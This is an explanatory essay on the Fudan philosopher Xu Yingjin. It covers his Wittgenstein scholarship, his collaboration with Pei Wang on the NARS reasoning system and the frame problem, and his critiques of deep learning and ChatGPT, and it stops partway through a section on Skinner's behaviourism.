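# Xu Yingjin, philosopher of artificial intelligence at Fudan University

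## Who is Xu Yingjin, and what posts has he held?

Xu Yingjin (徐英瑾, born in Shanghai in 1978) is a Chinese philosopher and a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai. He trained as a specialist on Ludwig Wittgenstein, the Austrian-born philosopher of language and logic, and has worked on the philosophy of artificial intelligence since 2006. He thinks a machine could in principle be intelligent, but that the AI industry is taking the wrong approach. He doesn't think deep learning (training many-layered artificial neural networks on examples) or the large language models that grew out of it, such as ChatGPT and its Chinese rival DeepSeek, will lead to general intelligence.

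Readers outside China may know him through the Berggruen Institute, a research institute whose international essay competition he won in 2024. In the institute's profile *Yingjin Xu*, he calls himself the philosophical representative of a "small-dataism" campaign among Mandarin speakers. Small dataism is his name for building AI that works from small amounts of locally held data, and he contrasts it with the "big dataism" he sees in the mainstream. His description doesn't indicate how many people belong to the campaign.

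### Degrees and appointments

Xu has spent nearly his whole career at Fudan University. Fudan's faculty page *Yingjin Xu* and its Chinese-language CV, *徐英瑾* (2022), give the same dates. He began a bachelor's degree in philosophy there in February 1996 and finished it in June 1999. By then he had started a combined master's and doctoral course in the same department, which he completed in June 2004. From July 2002 to June 2003, he was an exchange student in philosophy at the Salesian Pontifical University, a Catholic university in Rome.

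Fudan appointed Xu lecturer in September 2004 and associate professor in September 2007. From August 2007 to May 2008 he was a postdoctoral fellow in philosophy at the University of Notre Dame in the United States. Fudan's entry for that year reads "Postdoctoral Fellow and Associate Professor", but the second title is probably his new rank at Fudan rather than an American appointment. Fudan lists no later research post abroad.

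Some of his publications in the following years fit the American stay. Alvin Plantinga, a philosopher of religion, was then at Notre Dame. He argues that naturalism, the view that nature is all there is, undercuts itself, because if unguided evolution produced human minds, humans have little reason to trust their beliefs, including naturalism. Xu published an article on this argument in the *International Journal for Philosophy of Religion* in 2011. The same year he wrote about what the philosopher Jerry Fodor's attack on Darwinism means for natural theology, the attempt to reach conclusions about God by reason alone. In 2016 he published a "fivefold defence" of biological approaches to ethics. Evolution comes up again in his writing on AI.

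Xu became a full professor in September 2013, at age 34 or 35. A month later, the People's Publishing House released *Mind, Language and Machine*, his book on Wittgenstein and AI.

Fudan's centre for the study of Marxism abroad also lists Xu as a long-term research fellow (长聘研究员). His work connects to Marxism through two papers, from 2014 and 2017, on historical materialism, Marx's theory that material and economic conditions drive history. In the first, Xu asked what makes historical materialism a kind of materialism, and answered with "supervenience physicalism", the thesis that nothing can differ in any respect without some physical difference. In the second, he tried to rebuild the theory's foundations out of tropes, particular instances of properties (the redness of this apple, as distinct from redness in general). Both ideas are tools of analytic metaphysics that few Marxist scholars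 use. His 2017 book, *How Can Materialists Speak of Norms*, ranges from the same metaphysics to the philosophy of information technology. East China Normal University lists a 2019 review article on the book by one of its scholars, Z. Xu, in the journal *哲学分析* (*Philosophical Analysis*).

The most recent dated statement of Xu's posts is the author's note to his 2025 paper on the alignment of language models, *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战* ("The Philosophical Challenge That the 'Human–Machine Alignment Problem' Poses to DeepSeek"). In it he gives his titles as professor and doctoral supervisor in the School of Philosophy, Distinguished Professor of Fudan University, and academic adviser to the Pujiang National Laboratory, a Chinese state laboratory. He holds the advisory post even though he wants AI researchers to abandon language models, but the title alone is little evidence of influence.

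### The thesis on Wittgenstein's "phenomenology"

Xu's doctoral thesis is on the history of analytic philosophy, a tradition of close argument about language, logic and mind that is strongest in English-speaking countries. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell were among its founders. Wittgenstein changed its direction twice, so readers usually distinguish his early philosophy from his later work.

The early Wittgenstein, in the *Tractatus* (1921), held that a sentence is a logical picture of a possible fact. He thought analysis could in principle break every meaningful sentence down into elementary ones, each picturing a simple state of affairs. The late Wittgenstein, whose main book is the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), no longer believed in this hidden structure. He now held that a word gets its meaning from its use in "language games", shared activities such as giving orders or telling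 jokes, and that the things a word applies to need not all share a feature. A Chinese survey, *The Leading Contribution of Wittgenstein to Linguistic Theory*, credits his two periods with bringing about two branches of linguistics, semantics (the study of meaning) and pragmatics (the study of language in use). That is generous to Wittgenstein, but it shows how different the two philosophies are.

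The thesis deals with the years in between. Fudan translates its title as *Wittgensteinian Philosophy and the Enigma of Phenomenology during His Transitional Period*. The enigma is Wittgenstein's use of the word "phenomenology" for his own work in his writings from around 1930. The word ordinarily refers to the school that Edmund Husserl founded in Germany, which sets out to describe experience exactly as it appears to the person having it. *Wittgenstein and the problem of phenomenology* (Ometita 2015), a later doctoral thesis on the same subject, explains that Wittgenstein's usage has long puzzled interpreters because they generally regard phenomenology as foreign to the tradition of Russell and Frege, in which they place him. The puzzle was well known before Xu took it up. PhilArchive, an index of philosophical writing, lists a 1982 article by Herbert Spiegelberg, "Wittgenstein Calls his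 Philosophy 'Phenomenology'", which he offered as one more supplement to an earlier piece on the "puzzle".

A difficulty in the *Tractatus* helps to explain where the word came from. The book required elementary sentences to be independent, so that the truth of one never settles the truth of another. Sentences about colour don't meet this requirement. A spot in someone's field of vision that is red all over cannot also be green all over, yet "this is red" and "this is green" do not contradict each other in their logical form. In 1929 Wittgenstein responded that logicians would have to study the phenomena themselves before they could find the right notation for them. Ometita therefore places Wittgenstein's idea of phenomenology after his return to Cambridge that year.

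The idea then changed quickly. Park recounts in *Phenomenological Aspects of Wittgenstein's Philosophy* that Wittgenstein indicated around 1930 that his main project had once been to construct a purely phenomenological language, one that would describe only immediate experience, and that he had since given it up. He still went on relating his philosophy to phenomenology. An interpreter therefore has to settle at least whether Wittgenstein shared anything of substance with Husserl or had only borrowed a convenient word, and what remained of the phenomenology once he had abandoned the special language, including whether it turned into his later interest in how people ordinarily talk.

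In 2006 the thesis won China's National Outstanding Doctoral Dissertation Award, which Fudan records as a first prize. Xu was still writing on its subject in 2018, when he published a paper in the *Philosophical Forum* on why artificial general intelligence needs Husserl's concept of intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about something.

### Projects, offices and prizes

From October 2016 to October 2021, Xu was chief expert, in effect the lead investigator, of a National Major Social Science Project on the theory of knowledge, called Contemporary Epistemology Based on the Philosophy of Information Technology. Fudan's current page still lists him as chief expert, although the project has ended according to the dates on that page. In his 2025 paper, Xu acknowledges a newer national grant for a philosophical study of how artificial general intelligence relates to particular cultural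 settings.

Two of his smaller grants, both starting in October 2013, show his early interest in machine language. One funded a national project on natural language processing and the philosophical analysis of language, and the other a Shanghai municipal project on the philosophy of machine translation. A third small grant, from 2015 to 2018, was for work on errors in human reasoning, mainly the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. For example, they might think a woman is more likely to be both a bank clerk and a feminist than to be a bank clerk.

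Fudan lists Xu as deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Society for Epistemology, a council member of the Chinese Society for Modern Western Philosophy, and a foreign member of the Japanese society for the study of Nishida's philosophy. He also chaired the artificial intelligence section of the 2018 World Congress of Philosophy in Beijing, according to the profile *Yingjin Xu* from Georgetown University's Berkley Center.

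In 2009 Xu was named one of Shanghai's "Top Ten Emerging Scholars" in the social sciences and, according to Fudan, was the only philosopher in the group. In 2019 he won a first prize in the Zhang Shiying Philosophy Youth Award. His book *Mind, Language and Machine* won first prize in a national award for young authors of books on science, history and philosophy in 2015, and the Simian Original Award in 2022. Fudan's English list of his honours omits the Simian award. It appears in Xu's own statement for the Berggruen Institute and, in almost the same words, in the Berkley Center profile, so the two probably share a source.

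The Berggruen Institute gave him its essay prize in 2024 for a proposal to use small data to bring Confucian ideas into digital life. The institute calls the essay "How to Digitalize Confucianism on a Planetary Scale". Fudan's English title for what is most likely the same text is *Planetary Digital Life from a Confucian Perspective*.

Fudan, his employer, also calls the 2013 book "currently the most comprehensive and in-depth study" of the philosophy of AI in China. Around 2016, the Shanghai Forum's profile *Xu Yingjin*, on another Fudan website, made a similar claim, ranking the book first in the Chinese-speaking world. Fudan's description may well have been fair in 2013, but "currently" is harder to accept for a book that came out years before ChatGPT. The prizes are better evidence of the book's standing, since they at least suggest that people other than his employer thought well of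 it.

### Japanese philosophy and teaching

Xu also specialises in modern Japanese philosophy. According to his Shanghai Forum profile, he studies Nishida Kitaro, Kuki Shuzo, Watsuji Tetsuro and the post-war philosopher Omori Shozo. Nishida founded the Kyoto School, which combined Buddhist thought with German philosophy. Xu's article "Iki and Contingency" (*Asian Philosophy*, 2018) reconstructs Kuki's early aesthetics. *Iki*, the subject of Kuki's best-known book, is a Japanese ideal of restrained, worldly elegance. Another of Xu's papers, from 2016, argues that the aesthetics of the Kyoto School and Hegel are only superficially similar.

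This reading may show in his work on AI. The Chinese title of his newer national project uses the word 风土, literally "wind and earth", for a cultural milieu. Watsuji used the same word as the title of his book on how climate and landscape shape a people's way of life.

Fudan credits Xu with the university's first graduate course on twentieth-century Japanese philosophy, and in 2016 he was preparing an introduction to the subject for the online platform FutureLearn. Most of the courses Fudan lists for him are closer to AI, including one on artificial intelligence, language and ethics and another on the philosophy of mind.

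### Rules, networks and general intelligence

To follow Xu's arguments about AI, readers need to know a little about two ways of building it. In rule-based AI, which dominated the field for its first few decades, programmers write knowledge down as explicit symbols and rules ("if the patient has a fever and a rash, consider measles"), and the machine derives conclusions from them. Anyone can inspect the steps, but somebody has to think of the rules, and everyday life seems to need endlessly many.

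Deep learning does not use hand-written rules. Xu describes the procedure in his 2025 paper with a simplified network that has an input layer, a middle layer and an output layer. Each unit receives numbers from the units before it, and these determine whether it passes a signal on. At first the network's outputs are more or less random. Engineers compare them with the outputs they want, and an algorithm called backpropagation adjusts the strengths, or weights, of the connections to reduce the error. They repeat this until the actual and desired outputs match. What the network has learned is spread over its weights, and nobody can read it as a list of rules.

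A large language model is a neural network that engineers first train on vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, a stage called pre-training, and then train further to be useful. Xu illustrates pre-training with Chinese verbs. "Eat rice" and "drink tea" appear constantly in the text, "eat tea" now and then, and "drink rice" almost never, so the model learns to predict "tea" after "drink" without being told that tea is a liquid. Xu's dispute is in large part about whether such statistics can amount to an understanding of words.

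Xu wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can handle a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, as a person can. In the 2025 paper, he argues that its healthy development depends on giving up language models, although many engineers hope to reach AGI by making these models larger and training them better.

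## How did a Wittgenstein scholar come to work on AI?

In his statement for the Berggruen Institute, Xu says he has worked on philosophical issues about AI since 2006, "drawing on Wittgenstein's ideas". He went to Notre Dame a year later, so his time there can't have started this work.

The change appears gradually in his publications. Fudan University lists a 2007 article on the philosopher John Searle's criticism of Martin Heidegger's "perspectivism". Judging by its title, it isn't about AI, but both men matter to philosophical criticism of AI. Searle argued that a computer that only manipulates symbols doesn't understand them, and Hubert Dreyfus, another critic, drew on Heidegger. The earliest AI paper on Fudan's list dates from 2012, and Xu wrote it with the computer scientist Pei Wang. *How to Make Artificial Intelligence Capable of Speaking Human Language?* (Xu and Chen, 2022) cites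 another 2012 paper by Xu, a 49-page proposal for getting computers to understand Chinese. He modelled it on the work of Xu Shen, an ancient lexicographer who sorted Chinese characters into six types. So Xu was already interested in how to build such a system before his book on Wittgenstein and AI came out.

The subtitle of that book, *Mind, Language and Machine* (2013), describes it as a dialogue between Wittgenstein's philosophy and the philosophy of AI. Its guiding idea is that each has something to offer the other. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Wittgenstein's On Certainty?*, Xu (2014) gave the philosophy of AI two tasks. The first was to explore whether thinking machines are possible, and the second was to bring out the philosophical implications of particular ways of building them. He thought Wittgenstein could help with the second. Many of Wittgenstein's readers, however,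 think he addressed the first by showing that thinking machines are impossible.

### The dispute with Stuart Shanker

Xu answered these readers in *Does Wittgenstein Actually Undermine the Foundation of Artificial Intelligence?* (2016), which argues against the case Stuart Shanker made in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on the Foundations of AI* (1998). Xu regards Shanker's as the most systematic version of the Wittgensteinian argument against AI, and says it rests on Wittgenstein's own statements, the role of rule-following in language games, and a supposed alliance between AI and psychologism.

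The statements include a remark in the *Philosophical Investigations* that people say only of a human being, and of what is like one, that it thinks. In the argument from rule-following, a teacher asks a pupil to continue the series 2, 4, 6, and after 1,000 the pupil writes 1,004 and 1,008. These numbers are wrong by the standard of a practice in which people count, teach and correct one another, and no description of what caused them in the pupil's brain will show that they are wrong. A calculator that printed 1,004 would likewise only be doing what its circuits made it do. On this view a machine behaves in regular ways but doesn't follow rules, because following a rule involves being answerable to it.

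Frege and Wittgenstein both attacked psychologism, the view that the laws of logic and arithmetic describe how minds work. Penco (2024) writes in *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence* that Shanker connects Wittgenstein's hostility to AI with his criticism of a mechanistic and psychologistic picture of the mind, which leaves no room for standards of calculation. Shanker distinguishes mechanically following a rule from following a mechanical rule. A clerk who applies a rule so simple that it takes no thought is still applying it, but it doesn't follow that a mechanism going through the same steps is applying a rule.

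Xu set out to refute the whole reconstruction and replace its hostile Wittgenstein with one friendly to AI. His main reply, as Penco reports it, is that Shanker's criticism concerns the ideas of the old rule-based AI, whose builders often assumed that the mind works the same way. Xu argues that connectionist systems (neural networks) are far from psychologism, so the criticism doesn't apply to them and Wittgenstein can't have undermined AI as such.

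This seems right as a reply to the charge of psychologism. Anyone who claims that AI is impossible in principle has to rule out every way of building it, so one exception is enough to refute the claim. Penco describes a similar gap that another philosopher, Casey, found in the argument from Wittgenstein's remark about what is like a human being. If machines are not sufficiently like humans, it follows only that they don't think now. The conclusion that they never could requires the premise that they can never be sufficiently like humans, which nobody can establish in advance.

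Wittgenstein's own statements are also weaker support than Shanker needs. Penco finds that they became more ambivalent over time. Early on, Wittgenstein treated talk of thinking machines as a category mistake, like giving numbers a colour. Later he wrote of Turing's machines, "These machines are humans who calculate", which Shanker finds obscure and Penco reads as close to approval. AI researchers have also used Wittgenstein constructively. In 1974 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, drew on Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance to represent concepts such as "chair" by their typical features. A program can drop a feature, such as having four legs, when a particular chair lacks it.

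The rule-following objection is harder for Xu to answer. Replacing hand-written rules with a neural network's weights changes the mechanism that determines what the machine prints, but it doesn't supply a standard that makes 1,002 the correct way to continue the series. Penco credits a better reply to Neumayer, who suggested in 1986 that people might bring robots into their form of life by dealing with them. The machine would then be answerable to a rule because people corrected it and it responded. But on that account it hardly matters whether the machine is connectionist, so Xu's distinction between old and new AI adds little to the reply.

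Xu defends AI in general by pointing to neural networks, but he does not want to build AI that way. This is consistent, because he needs the networks only as a counterexample. But the system he prefers has explicit rules of inference, so he still has to explain why Shanker's objection wouldn't apply to it.

The title of his next book, *How Can Materialists Speak of Norms* (2017), raises the same question as rule-following: if everything is physical, what makes anything correct or incorrect? Zhu Xu published an eleven-page review of the book in 2019, which East China Normal University lists under the title "Normativity, Materialism and Historical Materialism". Abroad, Penco counts Xu Yingjin among the "compatibilists", who think Wittgenstein is compatible with AI.

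### The river-bed and the cost of truisms

The 2014 article uses Wittgenstein for the other task, judging particular designs. *On Certainty*, a set of notes from the end of his life, discusses propositions that nobody normally questions, such as the claim that the earth existed long before one's own birth. Wittgenstein compares them to the bed of a river, with everyday beliefs as the water. *River bed of Thoughts* (2023) quotes the passage. Part of the bank is hard rock that changes imperceptibly or not at all, and part is sand that the water washes away in one place and deposits in another. The same proposition may be tested by experience at one time and serve as "a rule of testing" at another.

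Philosophers call a statement analytic if it is true by virtue of meaning ("bachelors are unmarried") and empirical if its truth depends on how the world is. Xu reads Wittgenstein as saying that the boundary depends on the context of practical reasoning. A chemist measuring a liquid's boiling point relies on the thermometer. If the reading is absurd, the chemist tests the thermometer instead, and relies on something else to do it.

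Xu concludes from this that engineers modeling thought should build systems that are sensitive to context and that avoid representing large numbers of truisms in their processing. Otherwise the systems' representations won't be compact and their computations won't be efficient. He judges three approaches by this standard: one based on a "common sense law of inertia", the Bayesian approach (which treats degrees of belief as probabilities), and connectionism.

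The concern with efficiency is Xu's more than Wittgenstein's. *On Certainty* describes how certainty works among people, and Xu writes only that the proposal "seems to suggest" his lesson. The lesson is still sensible. People get by without reminding themselves that their cups will not dissolve when the telephone rings, and a machine that had to check every such fact would never start making tea. *Contextual Modeling*, one of two books Xu published in 2015, takes its title from the same concern with context.

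### Moving a kettle

AI researchers have long known the difficulty with truisms as the "frame problem". Suppose a household robot has to move a kettle from the table to the stove. Its programmers state in logic that after the move, the kettle is on the stove. The robot can't conclude from that statement alone that the walls are still white or that the cups are still in the cupboard. The programmers have to add statements about what the action leaves unchanged, which logicians call frame axioms. Since most actions leave most properties unchanged, M actions and N properties require almost M × N frame axioms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. With 20 actions and 50 properties, that comes to nearly 1,000.

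The common sense law of inertia is a way to avoid writing them all out. The robot assumes that an action does not change a property unless there is evidence that it does. But the robot still has to notice the evidence, for example that the water moves with the kettle or that a tea towel on the stove may catch fire. Most of what it knows, such as the date of the next election, is irrelevant. Checking whether each belief matters will take the robot far too long, but if it checks none, it may set the house on fire. The relevance problem is how to find the few beliefs that matter without first going through all the rest.

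Philosophers gave the name "frame problem" to this wider difficulty too. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, call Jerry Fodor's version the "loosest and grandest" reinterpretation. Fodor called it Hamlet's problem, the problem of "when to stop thinking". Xu and Wang address the wider version in their 2012 *Synthese* article, "The Frame Problem, the Relevance Problem, and a Package Solution to Both". They argue that the frame problem depends on relevance, so a proper treatment of relevance will solve both problems.

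By relevance they mean certain inferential relations among beliefs the system has acquired. These relations help it retrieve information and decide what to do when knowledge and time are short. They reject three existing tools: relevance logic, which requires premises to have a real connection with conclusions; the Bayesian approach; and description logic, a formal language for classifying things. In their view, none adequately accounts for shortages of knowledge and time. Their alternative is a system that Wang had designed from the start to handle these shortages.

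### Pei Wang and NARS

Wang taught computer science at Peking University before he moved to Indiana University in 1991, and he now teaches at Temple University in Philadelphia. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a co-translation of Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* into Chinese. His 1995 doctoral dissertation was on NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. He defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. The system must work with finite memory and processing power, accept new information of any content, and respond in real time.

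"Non-axiomatic" means that any belief about the world can be revised. In ordinary logic a statement is true or false, and a proof shows which, but in NARS its truth-value measures how far the system's experience supports it. Wang's *Experience-Grounded Semantics* also bases the meaning of a term on experience, defining it as the term's experienced relations with other terms. For example, "stove" means whatever a particular robot has learned to connect with stoves.

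This allows NARS to deal with relevance. Its sentences have a subject and a predicate, and its basic inferences are syllogisms, which combine two statements through a term they share. A task about putting a kettle on the stove can therefore lead the system to a belief that there is a towel on the stove, but has no direct link to beliefs about elections. The system gives its concepts and tasks different priorities, spends more time on those with high priority and lets others fade. It stops reasoning when its resources run out or something more urgent comes up, and it acts on the best answer so far.

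Such a system can miss relevant facts. If the robot's belief about the towel has faded, the towel burns. On Xu and Wang's assumptions, no system could guarantee finding every relevant fact. Their solution is still reasonable, but whether it is good enough in a real kitchen depends on how well the priorities work.

NARS grades each belief with two numbers. Let w be the total amount of evidence about a statement and w+ the positive part. Temple University's *Evidence and Uncertainty*, a set of Wang's course notes, gives the formulas:

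f = w+ / w

c = w / (w + k)

The first number, f, is the frequency, or the share of the evidence that is positive. The second, c, is the confidence, which grows with the amount of evidence. The positive constant k sets how much future evidence the system takes into account. For the statement "ravens are black", black ravens are positive evidence, ravens of other colours are negative evidence, and things that aren't ravens don't count as evidence.

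If k = 1 and the robot has seen ten ravens, nine of them black, then f = 9/10 = 0.90 and c = 10/11, or about 0.91. After it sees two more ravens, both white, f falls to 9/12 = 0.75, but its confidence, c, rises to 12/13, or about 0.92. The rise doesn't mean that the robot is surer that ravens are black. Temple University's *Measurements of Uncertainty* explains that a high confidence value makes a belief less sensitive to new evidence and doesn't bring it closer to reality.

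The constant k gives confidence a precise meaning. After k more observations, the frequency must lie between w+/(w + k), if they are all negative, and (w+ + k)/(w + k), if they are all positive. If nine of ten ravens were black, the frequency after the next raven will be between 9/11 and 10/11, or 0.82 and 0.91. The interval's width is k/(w + k), which equals 1 − c. More evidence narrows the interval and raises the confidence.

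Wang (2011) argues that any system open to new evidence needs at least two numbers for each belief, because it can't work out from one number how far to revise the belief. Nine black ravens out of ten and 900 out of 1,000 both give a frequency of 0.90, but one additional white raven lowers the first to 0.82 and the second only to 0.899. A Bayesian can also represent this difference with a probability distribution instead of a single probability, but has to start with a prior, an assumption about what is likely before any evidence comes in. *PLN and NARS* (2024), a comparison of NARS with another system for uncertain reasoning, presents the absence of such priors as a feature of Wang's approach.

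These numbers produce something like Wittgenstein's river-bed. A belief based on ten thousand observations has a confidence of 0.9999 and hardly moves, like the rock, while one based on two shifts like the sand. No finite amount of evidence brings confidence to 1, so even the rock can wear away. But Wittgenstein didn't think accumulated evidence was what made the rock hard. People are certain that they have two hands without having checked repeatedly, and they would doubt their eyes before they doubted that. He also wrote that it would be wrong to conclude that logic too is an empirical science. NARS puts all its beliefs on one empirical scale and keeps its rules of inference fixed, so it separates beliefs from rules more neatly than *On Certainty* does.

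Xu defends roughly this kind of division for language. In their 2022 article, Xu and Chen hold that surface grammar is empirical and changes, as Chinese grammar did under European influence. They think it rests on a small set of fixed ways to join simple signs, which they compare to a carpenter's mortise-and-tenon joints. They also think Noam Chomsky's universal grammar contains too much. If every speaker already had the switches for complicated grammars, they argue, a Chinese speaker should not find Japanese an extra burden. A follower of Chomsky could answer that speakers who have the switches must still learn to set them. Xu and Chen consider Wang's logic the closest existing fit to their view because it can represent common sense and many forms of inference, and can build up the grammar of a particular language from simpler structures.

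Wang's own results on language, though, are modest. *Selected Papers of Pei Wang* describes his 2013 paper on the subject as "some preliminary ideas and results". The same list includes practical uses of NARS, among them a NASA project on warning drivers of collisions and a Cisco project on spotting anomalies in cities. Both projects combined NARS with other techniques, including deep learning in the Cisco project. Wang is still developing the logic and published a second edition of his main book on it in 2025.

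NARS may also help explain Xu's interest in human error. His other book of 2015 was *Cognitive Prejudice*, and he began his project on the conjunction fallacy the same year. Wang had argued in 1996 that NARS can reproduce biases that psychologists observe in people. If so, some of these biases may be a normal result of reasoning with too little knowledge and time, and a machine without any of them would be a poor model of intelligence.

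### Back to Husserl

In 2018 Xu and Wang published a second joint article, "Why Is the Husserlian Notion of 'Intentionality' Needed by Artificial General Intelligence?" Fudan's lists give only Xu's name, but Wang's *Curriculum Vitae* has both. In the article Xu returned to phenomenology, the subject of his thesis. Husserl was interested in intentionality, the "aboutness" of thoughts, as part of experience, that is, how a thing appears to someone, whether or not it exists.

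The 2022 article helps to show why this matters for NARS. Xu and Chen divide theories of language into two camps. Plato, Frege and others treat words as labels for things in the world, while Locke, Husserl and the Japanese philosopher Omori Shozo hold that words primarily express the speaker's own ideas. In AI, the first camp corresponds to a "God's-eye view", in which programmers assume they already have adequate knowledge of some part of the world and write it into the machine. The second corresponds to a "mortal's view", in which programmers know only how the system's symbols bear on one another in inference. Xu places NARS on the mortal's side, which he supports because knowledge that programmers assume to be adequate leaves no room for revision.

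Here Xu departs from the later Wittgenstein, who attacked the idea that thinking is a hidden process accompanying speech. Xu and Chen think that studying language only as speech behaviour is superficial, and they want engineers to model the mental architecture behind it.

Xu made his break with Wittgenstein explicit in a 2020 article on Omori. Wittgenstein had argued that a private language, one whose words only its speaker could understand, is impossible because nothing would distinguish using a word correctly from merely seeming to. Xu argues that AGI needs a private language of some kind. In his view, no other system can fully understand how a given system construes a symbol, and he suggests NARS as a way to build in this privacy. He acknowledges the conflict with Wittgenstein and looks to Omori for help in refuting him. He describes Omori's philosophy as a mixture of "Wittgensteinian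 terminology and a Husserlian core", a description that would also suit much of Xu's own work on AI.

The conflict may be smaller than he thinks. Two NARS systems with different histories will connect "stove" with different things, and neither will grasp everything the other means by it. But an engineer could read the connections in the first system's memory. Wittgenstein argued against the possibility of a language that only its speaker could understand, even in principle, and a machine's language isn't private in that sense if others can read its memory.

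## Why does he reject deep learning as the road to general intelligence?

Xu's case against deep learning has changed along with the technology. In January 2021, when he and Chen Meng, then a doctoral student at Fudan, submitted their article on how AI could speak human language, they were thinking of translation software, smart speakers and simple chatbots. Two years later Xu wrote about what ChatGPT might do to science. In 2025 he united his objections for the first time, arguing that language models inherit the faults of behaviourism, the view that psychology should describe stimuli and responses and leave inner processing aside.

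### Four complaints from before ChatGPT

Xu and Chen hold that being able to speak some language is both necessary and sufficient for intelligence. If aliens landed and talked with people for two hours in fluent English, Chinese and Japanese, nobody would have grounds to call them unintelligent. If the aliens stayed silent in orbit, people would still have to assume that they had a language, because without one they could hardly have organised the work of building a spaceship.

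Xu and Chen thought the language technology of 2021 fell short, partly because separate programs translated, recognised speech and searched documents, while a single human brain does all three. They didn't expect these programs to be combined in the foreseeable future, since different companies owned them and had built them on different principles. Language research also had little to do with research on common-sense reasoning, although people use language to make decisions and to persuade one another.

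Their other two complaints are about big data. Deep learning needs huge numbers of examples that people have written or prepared, so Xu and Chen said that it "exploits" human intelligence and shines only by reflected light, like the moon. They also thought it couldn't cope with puns, metaphors and irony, whose meaning depends on the situation. They expected it to have the same trouble with dialects and minority languages with little text on the internet, although a person can learn a dialect from a few teachers.

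The forecast about integration proved wrong within two years. The article lists four jobs for an ideal assistant: sorting email, summarising long documents, translating, and drafting a speech from a few keywords. A single language model now does all four, and no company had to merge its separate tools to achieve this. The complaint about metaphor now looks almost as mistaken. In his 2025 paper, Xu himself compares DeepSeek's explanation of a novelist's unusual figure of speech to the work of a language expert. Dialects remain a fair worry, because a method that learns from large amounts of text will do worst where there is little of it.

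The charge of exploitation confuses training with use. Xu and Chen write that such systems can hardly produce suitable answers without the internet, but a trained model can run on a computer with no connection. The model does depend on the people who wrote its training text, as a child depends on the people who talk to it, but it learns from far more language. By common estimates, a child hears at most about a hundred million words before its teens, while DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly a hundred thousand times as many. Xu is right that people have some way of learning language from far less data.

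The article's own test causes him more trouble. Today's language models can keep up a two-hour conversation in English, Chinese and Japanese, so by the standard Xu and Chen applied to the aliens, nobody has grounds to call the models unintelligent. To resist this, Xu has to say that the models only appear to speak. He can't show that from the conversation alone, so he has to examine how the models produce it, as he does in his later argument.

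Xu and Chen also sketched an alternative. They argued that researchers should work out the general architecture of a mind before turning to applications, as Newton's mechanics came before the engineering based on it. The architecture would need some connection to a body, though not necessarily a human one. Following the linguist Ronald Langacker, they analysed the concept "enter" into an object, a path from a source to a goal, and a container. A bat that navigates by echoes and a pigeon that navigates by the earth's magnetic field could share this schema despite their very different senses. Engineers might therefore give a machine the concept without copying human eyes or legs. Xu and Chen admitted that nobody had a mature method for turning such schemas into algorithms.

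### Science without faces

In *ChatGPT 时代我们的“脸面”何在* ("Where Is Our 'Face' in the Age of ChatGPT?"), Xu (2023) makes a different kind of objection, about what the technology does to the people who use it. He starts from a 1935 essay on masks by Watsuji, one of the Japanese philosophers he studies. A face shows some of what a person is thinking and hides the rest, and Xu argues that people need it to do both. Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* imagines aliens who can read one another's thoughts and whose science is far ahead of ours. Xu thinks they would do badly, because no brain could process everything in everyone else's mind and no inventor could stop others from stealing an idea.

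Xu argues that science has faces too. A published paper presents a result and leaves out the scientist's private life. Readers also know who is responsible for any mistakes, and publication in a good journal is evidence of competence. Search engines didn't change this, since they lead to a source with a named author. ChatGPT mixes the words of countless people and returns an answer with no author. Xu calls it a statistical average of how people talk, with no view of its own and no responsibility for errors. He also expects its users to lose their individuality, much as a kingdom whose king made everyone order takeaway meals would be saved some trouble but soon have no cooks worth remembering.

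Xu wrote this within about three months of ChatGPT's release, and part of it applies only to that version, which could not look up recent events or cite sources. Chatbots now search the web and link to what they find, but the links don't show which authors shaped the model during training, so his point about credit still holds. His description of ChatGPT as an average is less accurate, because the model's predictions depend on the preceding text. After half of a proof in number theory, the likely continuation is what a number theorist would write, which is far from what the average person would write.

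His historical examples are also weak. He says that many inventions came from a few gifted people working without social support, citing Pasteur's discovery of bacteria and Jack Kilby's invention of the integrated circuit. But Kilby worked for Texas Instruments, and Antonie van Leeuwenhoek had seen bacteria in the seventeenth century. Xu has a better argument for spreading research across many methods. A general who sends scouts in many directions is more likely to find the enemy, and a field that puts nearly all its money into one method may miss a better one.

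### Books for wider readers

Xu presented these views to a wider audience in his book 如何教人工智能说人话 (*How to Teach AI to Speak Human Language*), which the Commercial Press published in 2023. The book has nearly the same title as his article with Chen and includes a longer report on how ChatGPT handles unusual uses of Chinese measure words, the equivalents of "flock" or "bunch".

The University of Toronto Press published Xu's *Fifteen Lectures on Artificial Intelligence Philosophy* in English in April 2026. The Chinese original probably dates from 2021. According to the publisher's description, the book keeps the conversational style of a lecture and draws on Heidegger, Husserl, Fodor and Searle, all of whom also matter to his academic work.

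Some of Xu's colleagues are more hopeful about the current technology. In *哲学 AI* ("Philosophical AI"), Sun, Jia and Zhang (2026) criticise a "negative" philosophy of AI that only tries to keep humans and machines apart, and call for a "positive" one that supplies concepts for AI's development. Sun Xiangchen, also a professor of philosophy at Fudan, demonstrates the idea by debating an AI agent modelled on a well-known living philosopher. One of his co-authors is the president of Microsoft AI Asia, so the optimism isn't surprising. Xu also wants philosophers to supply concepts for building AI, but he thinks the engineers have already absorbed the wrong ones.

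### From Skinner's rats to the internet

In the 2025 paper that sets out this diagnosis, Xu takes his definition of behaviourism from the philosopher George Graham. Under this definition, psychology is about observable behaviour and treats the mind as a black box. It describes behaviour without mental words such as "belief", and if it borrows such words for convenience, it must eventually replace them with descriptions of behaviour.

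B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist, trained animals by controlling the consequences of what they did. A rat gets food if it presses a lever when a light comes on, and may get an electric shock if it doesn't. With enough repetition the rat presses reliably, and the trainer doesn't need to know what goes on in its head. Xu stresses how slow this training is. During the Second World War Skinner trained pigeons to guide missiles, and Xu says the American military stopped the project because the training took too long. Skinner's own account puts more of the blame on officials who couldn't take the idea seriously.

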